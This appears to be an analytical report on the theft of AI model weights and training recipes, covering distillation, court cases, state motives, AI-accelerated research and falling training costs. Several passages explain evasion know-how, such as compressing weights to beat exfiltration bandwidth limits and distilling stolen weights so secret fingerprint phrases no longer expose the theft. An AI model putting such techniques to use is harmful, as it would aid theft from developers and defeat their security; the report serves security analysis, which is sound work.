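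Hiring has limits too. A new employee remembers the main ideas from one area of work, so theft is more useful to a company that wants the complete code, the results of failed experiments or the work of several teams at once. If a developer divides its secrets among teams, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, each person who leaves takes less knowledge with them, and D grows.

A company that uses a stolen recipe is also hard to catch. Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's answers how its developer cleaned the data or chose the training settings. If they become suspicious, the company can reply that its own researchers had the same idea, and that may be true. Computer logs can show that an employee copied files before leaving, but not what the next employer did with them.

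### Why selling a stolen model does not pay

Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. The owner has more chips and more customers, so it can produce each answer more cheaply.

The difference comes largely from how busy the servers are. Suppose a B200 server, at the earlier price of $76 an hour, can generate 36 million tokens an hour at full load. An owner that keeps it 60 per cent busy pays about $3.50 per million tokens. A thief with few customers, whose server is 15 per cent busy, pays about $14. The owner has already paid for training, so it can cut its price almost to the cost of running the model if a competitor appears. This reduces the thief's advantage of having no training costs to recover.

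Banerjee's example of a thief is Russia, which lacks the necessary chips. His argument about cost is weaker for a large AI company, which might run the model nearly as cheaply as the owner does. The risk of getting caught matters more to such a company.

Banerjee suggests a way to catch a company selling a stolen model. The developer trains its model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then types the phrase into any service it suspects. A thief who doesn't know the phrase would struggle to find it, although further training might weaken the response. Once the developer has identified its model, it can sue, and a court could order the thief to stop selling the model. A company with customers, investors and a known address has much more to lose from a lawsuit than a criminal gang.

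Selling might be profitable only if the stolen model is unreleased and offers better value than anything on the market. Banerjee expects the owner to respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back, though he concedes that corporate bureaucracy might delay the release. Safety testing could also delay it.

Banerjee wrote the post in about an hour and offers no data. There has been no confirmed theft of frontier weights, so nobody has tested his argument in practice.

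### What a rival could do with weights in private

A company that keeps the stolen model to itself avoids most of these problems. Its engineers could study how the model processes a question, but they would learn little about the training recipe from the weights. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because it might reveal secrets when asked. A reader who replied to his post doubts that current models contain much information of this kind.

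A rival's staff could also use the stolen model for their own work. They would gain little from a model already on sale, because they can usually buy access to it, but more from an unreleased one. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging developer could steal to catch up. But research also requires experiments, which need chips, so making the researchers' own work five times faster would speed up overall progress by less.

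The third use is as a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. After the words "The price", for example, the teacher might give "rose" 60 per cent, "fell" 30 per cent and "of" 10 per cent. Someone who has the weights can read all these probabilities and train the student to match them by reducing

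L = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. L is zero when the two models agree exactly. A paying customer usually sees only the chosen token, and so learns much less about the teacher from each answer.

| | Answers bought from the owner | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the student can learn from | The text of the answers | The text, the probabilities and any reasoning that the owner hides |
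| Cost of the teacher's answers | The owner's advertised price | Chips to run the model |
| How the owner can interfere | Filters, limits on use, account bans | Not at all |
| Traces left with the owner | Every question | Traces of the break-in only |
| Legal position | Usually a breach of the owner's terms | Theft |

A student distilled from the stolen model has its own weights, so comparing them with the stolen ones would not expose the theft. The student would probably not react to a secret phrase either, unless the phrase appeared in its training material. The rival still has to pay for the student's training, and the student may not match the teacher. But distillation is probably the best use of stolen weights for a company that wants to sell a product, because it gives the company a model it can show publicly, unlike the stolen one.

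### Google's supercomputer files

The best-documented theft of AI know-how concerned how to run large training jobs. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the evidence totaled more than 2,000 pages.

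While Ding was still at Google, the Chinese technology company Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

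In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

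On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus.

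Accounts of the case describe Ding's plans and pitches to investors but no working supercomputer. A new company would have needed thousands of chips, and the money to buy them, to use most of what he took. Amazon and Microsoft would have had far more use for the same files. Both design their own chips, and Reuters reports that Google intended some of the stolen blueprints to give it an advantage over them.

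### xAI's staff and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI came closer to accusing a frontier developer of benefiting from a stolen recipe when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. The company alleged that Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock, resigned three days later, and took secrets about its chatbot Grok to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

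That September, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's employees to obtain confidential information, including source code. In a later version of the complaint, xAI alleged that Li had disclosed secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Konduparty (2026), xAI said OpenAI was interested in advanced training techniques.

Judge Rita Lin twice dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI. In February 2026, she noted that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced the employees to steal or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

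In June, Lin rejected the amended complaint and barred xAI from filing it again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The ruling leaves companies considerable freedom to learn from the people they hire.

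Lin's rulings do not prove that OpenAI learned nothing, because she was judging whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, not weighing evidence at a trial. More may emerge from a separate criminal case. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said the FBI was trying to prove that Li stole trade secrets and intended to use them for OpenAI's benefit.

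### Has any rival measurably gained?

No public evidence shows that a company built a better model because it had a competitor's stolen recipe. In the Google case, prosecutors proved that Ding copied files, but the likely users had no supercomputer on which to use them. In the OpenAI case, OpenAI was capable of using a rival's recipe, but xAI could not allege facts showing that OpenAI had used anything. Hackers put Mistral code up for sale in May 2026, but there is no sign that a rival bought it.

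This absence of evidence is only weak reassurance. To measure a gain, an investigator would need to know how good the rival's model would have been without the theft. Public estimates of progress in algorithms are too rough for that, and the effect of a theft that halved the rival's computing needs would fall within their margin of error. The rival's code and messages might reveal the gain, but a court would first have to order the rival to hand them over.

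### Distillation without theft

Companies can distil a competitor's model without stealing its weights. They can send questions to the competitor's public service, keep the best answers and train on those. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer only once and can reuse it.

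In February 2026, Anthropic described a far larger operation, accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security reports that Google's security researchers documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

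Even at this scale, the answers are cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000, about 0.25% of a $190 million training run. That is less than the $1 million budget of an attack rated OC3 on RAND's scale, and the developer gets a steady supply of answers without a break-in. The developer still has to pay for managing the accounts, checking the answers and training the student model.

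On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint warning about the practice. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies also said which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

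Chinese officials had already answered this criticism in private, telling US officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers outside China use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a company that does this without permission may be breaking a contract even if it commits no crime.

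The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, has called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, which fits either view.

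Neither side has published a measurement that would settle how much distillation helps. The Chinese open-weight models discussed earlier have stayed several months behind the best closed models, and the gap has not steadily grown or shrunk. That could mean that distillation contributes little, or that these models would have fallen further behind without it.

Distillation also has limits. A student model trained on bought answers does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that the gains may not last, because American companies are getting better at detecting and blocking it.

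### What this suggests about the demand for stolen weights

The scale of distillation shows that some companies want the capabilities of their competitors' models badly enough to break the owners' terms of service. But distillation also gives them less reason to steal the weights. A company that can buy millions of useful answers for under a million dollars would gain from theft only what the full model offers beyond those answers, and it would risk criminal charges.

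Better defences against distillation would make stolen weights worth more to a rival. Developers already hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly because it would help a competitor train a student model. This protection is imperfect. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. If developers close such gaps and block suspicious accounts more reliably, the answers rivals can buy will become scarcer and less informative. A developer that succeeds against distillation may therefore need to guard its weights more closely.

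## What would states gain?

A government can run a stolen model in secret for its own spies, soldiers and scientists without selling it, so price competition and lawsuits matter much less to it than to a rival company. What the government gains depends on how many chips and AI engineers the country has.

| State | With stolen weights | With a stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI industry, plenty of chips | Runs many copies, trains its own models on the answers, speeds up its research | Uses it in the next training run |
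| Skilled researchers, too few chips | Runs fewer copies | Trains better models on the chips it has |
| No AI industry | Uses it for hacking, weapons research or surveillance | Can do little except sell it or plan sabotage |

China has a large AI industry but far fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The estimate is old and is based on a minority of the world's clusters. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than China has.

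### States without an AI industry

A small state could afford to train a frontier model. The $190 million run in the earlier example costs about as much as two advanced fighter jets. But the state would also need thousands of connected chips, a huge body of text and engineers who have managed such a run before, and a stolen recipe supplies none of these.

Running stolen weights is far easier. At the earlier rental price, a hundred B200 servers cost about $67 million a year. If each server handles five long tasks at once, as in the earlier illustration, the state could run 500 tasks at once. An intelligence agency would probably buy its own chips, because a foreign provider might notice what it was running.

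States would most obviously use a stolen model for hacking. Most criminals gain little from a better model because easy victims are plentiful, but a spy agency needs to get into particular ministries, banks and arms manufacturers, some of which are well defended. A model that can turn obscure flaws into working exploits would help most against these well-defended targets, though the advantage would last only until open models caught up a few months later.

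A state could also use the model for weapons research. Terrorist groups that want chemical or biological weapons struggle to find laboratories, materials and a safe place to work. A state can provide all three and may lack only expertise. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that could fill this gap by replacing world-leading specialists. States that can train or hire such specialists gain less. The Soviet Union, for example, ran an enormous biological weapons programme decades before language models existed.

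Surveillance is a weaker reason to steal a model. Suppose that ten million people each write 1,000 tokens of messages a day, and that a server can process 36 million tokens an hour. Twelve servers could process all the messages for about $8 million a year. But a free model can already sort messages by topic or flag criticism of the government, so a better model would add little.

A state without chips does have one direct use for a recipe, which is sabotage. Thiergart warned in *Security* (2025), a talk on defending AI data centres, that knowing how a company builds its models helps an attacker sabotage the work. Weights can help too, because someone with a copy can search in private for inputs that make the model fail, then use them against a government that relies on it.

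Many of these states could not steal the weights themselves. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes wide differences in hacking skill between states. But a government can buy hacking tools it cannot develop. His example is the Israeli company NSO Group, which sold governments software that could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

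### The case for stealing recipes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that China had more to gain from stealing American companies' algorithmic secrets than from stealing the weights they had then. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He expected American companies to pull years ahead unless their secrets leaked. Within a few years, he wrote, the algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger.

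Aschenbrenner also thought that training secrets needed strong protection years before weights did, because a company works out how to build a powerful model long before it has the finished weights. He believed that companies were already inventing the methods for the next generation, including new uses of reinforcement learning and model-written training text. A spy could steal those methods in 2024, before the weights they would produce existed. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe.

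If training methods improve threefold each year, a stolen recipe is worth as much as Aschenbrenner suggested only to a country whose own methods are two to four years out of date.

More recent evidence supports his emphasis on algorithms. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

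Ladish says that Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion, and that China used them to build a similar aircraft. China already had aircraft factories and engineers, just as it now has AI companies that could use a stolen training recipe.

### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, although the company reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the compute and budget.

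A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

F ≈ 6 · N · T

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only a small share of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as many operations, though it would probably also have produced a better model.

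DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the training so that the chips spent less time waiting for data from one another. An American recipe written for faster connections would have needed similar changes to work well on these chips.

Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole these methods. Its success suggests that a good recipe is valuable to a country short of chips, but also that Chinese engineers can develop one themselves. DeepSeek was short of chips only in a relative sense, since analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, which few countries' AI companies could match.

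### How much would a recipe add now?

A stolen recipe would let Chinese companies match American efficiency, but American companies would still have the recipe and more chips. A simple model shows how far behind China would then be. Multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute", and suppose that the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. A follower with equally good methods but only 1/n of the compute trails by

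lag = ln(n) / ln(G) years

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, G is 15, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is about seven months behind. If algorithms improve sixfold, G is 30 and the lag is just under six months.

These figures fall within the three to eight months by which the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones. The chip shortage could therefore explain the whole gap. If so, Chinese methods are already about as good as American ones, and a stolen recipe would add little.

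The match may be a coincidence. A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much one company uses for one training run, and American companies also have stronger models that they have not yet released. Distillation may let Chinese companies compensate for weaker methods, or their methods may be good partly because of earlier thefts.

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that distillation was one of several causes of China's rapid progress, and that others were at least as important. She described Chinese researchers as innovative, but also warned that American companies were exposed to break-ins and disloyal insiders. Innovation and theft may both have contributed to China's progress, and test scores cannot show how much each did.

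Aschenbrenner expected closed models to pull well ahead of open ones if companies kept their secrets. By late 2026 closed models had not done so, which might mean that secrets leaked or that other companies could rediscover them quickly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, support the second explanation. They depend heavily on reinforcement learning, one of the methods he wanted American companies to protect. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with a paper describing how it had trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

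That example concerns a broad idea that was visible in a product. A new way to choose training data would leave fewer clues in the product, so China might take much longer to work it out without a spy.

### Stealing a model that can do AI research

Weights would be worth much more if the model could help build its successors, like Banerjee's hypothetical model that makes AI research five times faster. The theft of a similar model is a turning point in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In the scenario's supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), China stays about six months behind the United States until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced American model.

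Aschenbrenner feared this kind of theft most. He thought a country that had been far behind could use the stolen model to automate its own AI research, and the United States would lose its lead.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on *AI 2027* before its release, argues that once AI speeds up AI research tenfold, a company needs to protect its weights against the most capable states, and soon afterwards its algorithmic secrets. He says it also needs to stop outsiders from secretly using the model on the company's own computers. Such access would be especially useful to a state with no chips, because the model would run on the victim's chips.

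Greenblatt says "tenfold" could mean that overall progress in AI software becomes ten times faster, or that only the researchers' work does. In the second case, other parts of the process could still hold progress back, and he thinks complete protection against states might be less important.

A little arithmetic shows what such a model could do for a follower. Measure the gap between two countries in months of progress at the normal speed, and let a and b be the leader's and follower's speeds as multiples of it. After t months,

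gap(t) = gap(0) + (a − b) · t

Suppose the follower starts six months behind and the leader has a model that makes its progress five times faster. Without a comparable model, the follower is 54 months behind after a year. If it steals the model and gets the same benefit, the gap stays at six months. To overtake the leader, the follower would also need another advantage, such as more chips or a leader that pauses to test its models for safety.

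This calculation exaggerates the gain from theft, because the follower would have its own, less capable research models. But the difference between older and newer models is now large enough to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

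A follower seven months behind might therefore have agents that complete between a third and a half as many of these tasks. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

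If models can find new training methods, a thief who steals the weights also gets a tool for rediscovering the recipe. OpenAI's researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights behind the main training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They complained about the agents' judgement and the quality of some of their work, but they value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

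### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data about the company's models, training and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

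This was not a controlled experiment, and many of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real research. Still, the acceleration surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because companies have stronger models that they have not released. A state would most want to steal those unreleased models.

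Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could learn something useful even from an outsider's description of its research.

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on the company's internal index to more compute and organisational investment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capability index, so a company with enough chips can apparently get close to the frontier without much acceleration from AI.

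Suppose the leader progresses at 1.9 times the normal speed and a follower with older agents at 1.4 times. The second figure is invented. Each year, the follower would fall behind by another six months of normal progress. Stealing the leader's newest model could prevent this until the model became outdated. That is a substantial gain for a country with a large AI industry, though much smaller than the sudden leap in Banerjee's hypothetical or *AI 2027*.

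The thief would also need a lot of chips. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, based on the prices it charges customers. A B200 server rents for about $1,800 a day, so spending that much on each of 1,000 researchers would pay for about 1,300 servers, or more than 10,000 chips. The agents probably need fewer, because OpenAI's prices cover more than the cost of chips. But a country short of chips would have to divide them between running the agents and testing their ideas. A country with no AI industry would lack both the researchers to direct the agents and the chips for the experiments.

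### Could a state steal the weights repeatedly?

A stolen research model quickly becomes outdated when progress is fast. If the leader moves at five times the normal speed, a model stolen six months ago is 30 months of normal progress behind. A state that relied on stolen weights would have to keep stealing newer ones.

In *AI 2027*, China steals a model from an American company, which then closes many of the fast outgoing internet connections at its data centres. The company's next model takes up about 10 terabytes, and copying it out would take more than three months, giving investigators that long to notice the theft.

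A limit of this kind allows roughly 1.3 megabytes a second. If the 10-terabyte file stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief who first compressed each weight to 4 bits could copy the file in about 23 days. A one-terabyte model would take nine days without compression. One kilobyte of notes about a new training method would take less than a thousandth of a second.

Greenblatt has become less optimistic about such limits because developers may get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and less from its size. A thief might also use distillation to fit much of that ability into a smaller file. He guessed that in the *AI 2027* scenario China would again have stolen at least the results of reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights.

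The disagreement is partly about how good security can be. Greenblatt calls security "state-proof" if even one of China's highest-priority cyber operations would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. A commenter with experience in formal computer security replied that no company could protect a file in regular use that well, and that companies would refuse to adopt the measures needed to try. Banerjee, by contrast, thinks a thief might get only "one chance", because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, though he also says that many successful thefts would not surprise him.

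Preventing repeated thefts of secrets is harder still. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce some from memory. He assumes that about 0.5 per cent of them, or five people, are passing information to China, a rate based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Nobody has found five such spies, but even one could keep reporting new methods for years, whereas a company that detects a huge file leaving can cut the connection.

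Dean's definition of good protection reflects how little a spy needs. Under it, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of preventing an attacker from getting more than one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of findings from the past month. He writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his example of 1 kilobyte a month against 2 terabytes gives a factor of two billion.

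### Would a state share stolen weights?

A state could sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests that a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but also gives reasons to doubt it, including that free models are only a few months behind. For $100 million, the buyer could instead rent about 150 B200 servers for a year and run a free model on them. It would pay for the stolen model only if it urgently needed something that free models could not do.

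Selling also puts the thief's own advantage at risk. Each new copy makes it more likely that the developer discovers the theft, tightens its security and stops the thief from getting the next model. The buyer might use the model against the seller or pass it on to someone who would. A state could help an ally by keeping the weights and letting the ally send questions to the model, which would also let the state see what the ally asks.

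Publishing the weights would destroy the thief's advantage. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this because it would reveal the theft and damage their relations with the victim's government. A state with few chips of its own might still see some benefit in publishing them to wreck a foreign company's business, especially if it thought the company would soon discover the theft anyway.

A country with a large AI industry could also distil the stolen model into a new one and let a domestic company publish the new model under its own name. The company would look like any other developer of open-weight models. The government would lose some of its advantage, but it could weaken foreign competitors and win users for its own industry without admitting the theft.

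Weights can also spread against the thief's wishes. Ladish argues that the states willing to steal a powerful model are probably not the most careful ones, especially if they feel they are losing a race. If the thief's security is worse than the developer's, another state can steal the model from the thief. Thiergart points out that countries other than China and the United States also have strong cyber forces and reasons to attack.

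## Can a stolen recipe reach weaker attackers later?

A gang or terrorist group that cannot afford a large training run today might still benefit from a stolen recipe later. Training might become cheap enough for the group, or it might apply some of the stolen techniques to a free model or use them to train a small specialised one. It might also download weights that someone richer has trained with the recipe and published.

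| Route | What is documented | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training becomes affordable | Costs have fallen steadily for years; nobody has measured the effect of a leak | Two to four years for a hundredfold fall |
| Stolen techniques on a free model | Published techniques work well; no known case involves stolen ones | Days to months |
| A small specialised model | Several exist, often with public recipes | Weeks to months, given experts and data |
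| Someone else trains a model and publishes it | Companies often publish weights; no known case began with a stolen recipe | Half a year or more |

The last route probably matters most for the weakest attackers, because they need neither money for training nor engineers who understand the recipe.

### Waiting for training to get cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year, because chips improve and so do algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends in a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p:

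b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement has two effects:

- **The access effect.** A given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to reach it.
- **The performance effect.** A given sum of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move on to something new.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. After further improvements, the smaller company can train one too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has a much better model.

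In practice the leaders' budgets also grow, which widens their lead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model today and the cost of matching it falls threefold a year. Two years later, anyone with the same methods could match that model for $11 million, while the leader would be spending about $1.2 billion on a new one.

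Two older examples fit a threefold yearly fall in cost fairly well. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell nearly fourfold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to drop from C₀ to C₁ is

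t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g) years

A capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after 4.2 years if costs fell threefold each year, or after two years if they fell tenfold each year. On RAND's scale, $1 million is the upper limit for an operation at OC3, the level of crime syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability could be falling faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging the results and 60-fold by another. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent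 chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One objection is that a few wasteful early models, such as xAI's Grok, make later progress look faster than it was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author replies that the fall was still 16- to 26-fold at three capability levels where no such model appears. Some of the efficient models may also have been trained on stronger models' answers. If so, part of the fall comes from distillation, and someone with only a recipe would not get the full gain.

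| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimate of progress in algorithms | 4.2 years |
| 4.5-fold | The same, plus Epoch AI's 49 per cent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar | 3.1 years |
| 9-fold | Newer estimate of progress in algorithms, plus better chips | 2.1 years |
| 20-fold | The forecast that MIRI published | 1.5 years |

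### What a leak does to the date

These times assume that everyone has the leader's methods. Suppose instead that public methods are a year behind. If the price falls threefold each year, an outsider's price would start at $300 million and take 5.2 years to reach $1 million. If it falls tenfold each year, it would start at $1 billion and take three years. In both cases, a leak of the recipe could bring the date forward by at most a year.

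A stolen recipe may not help weaker attackers train a model any sooner. If other researchers would have found the same techniques within a year, those techniques will be public long before the training run costs $1 million. While a gang that stole the recipe waits for prices to fall, public methods will overtake what it stole. The theft helps such a gang only if researchers elsewhere read the recipe and build on it, or if spies keep stealing newer ones.

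The cost may also fall more slowly as the runs get smaller. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, the design that uses only part of a model for each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. At the October prices for H100 chips, the smaller run would cost about $190 and the larger about $19 million. As improvements bring a capability within reach of smaller runs, further improvements of this kind therefore help less.

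The outlook may be better for small actors, and so more worrying for everyone else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found so many techniques for large runs because they were building large runs. People with little compute might look for different techniques, as some university researchers already do. But these researchers usually publish, so an attacker would not have to steal their techniques.

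Companies and states with medium-sized clusters of chips will be the first outsiders to benefit from falling costs. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer techniques would cut this to about 10²⁶. At the prices used earlier, the cost would drop from $570 million to $190 million. That saving doesn't help a terrorist group, but it worries backslashN because Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would publish new algorithms and rely on monitoring all the clusters large enough to use them. The less compute a frontier model needs, the more clusters monitors would have to find and track.

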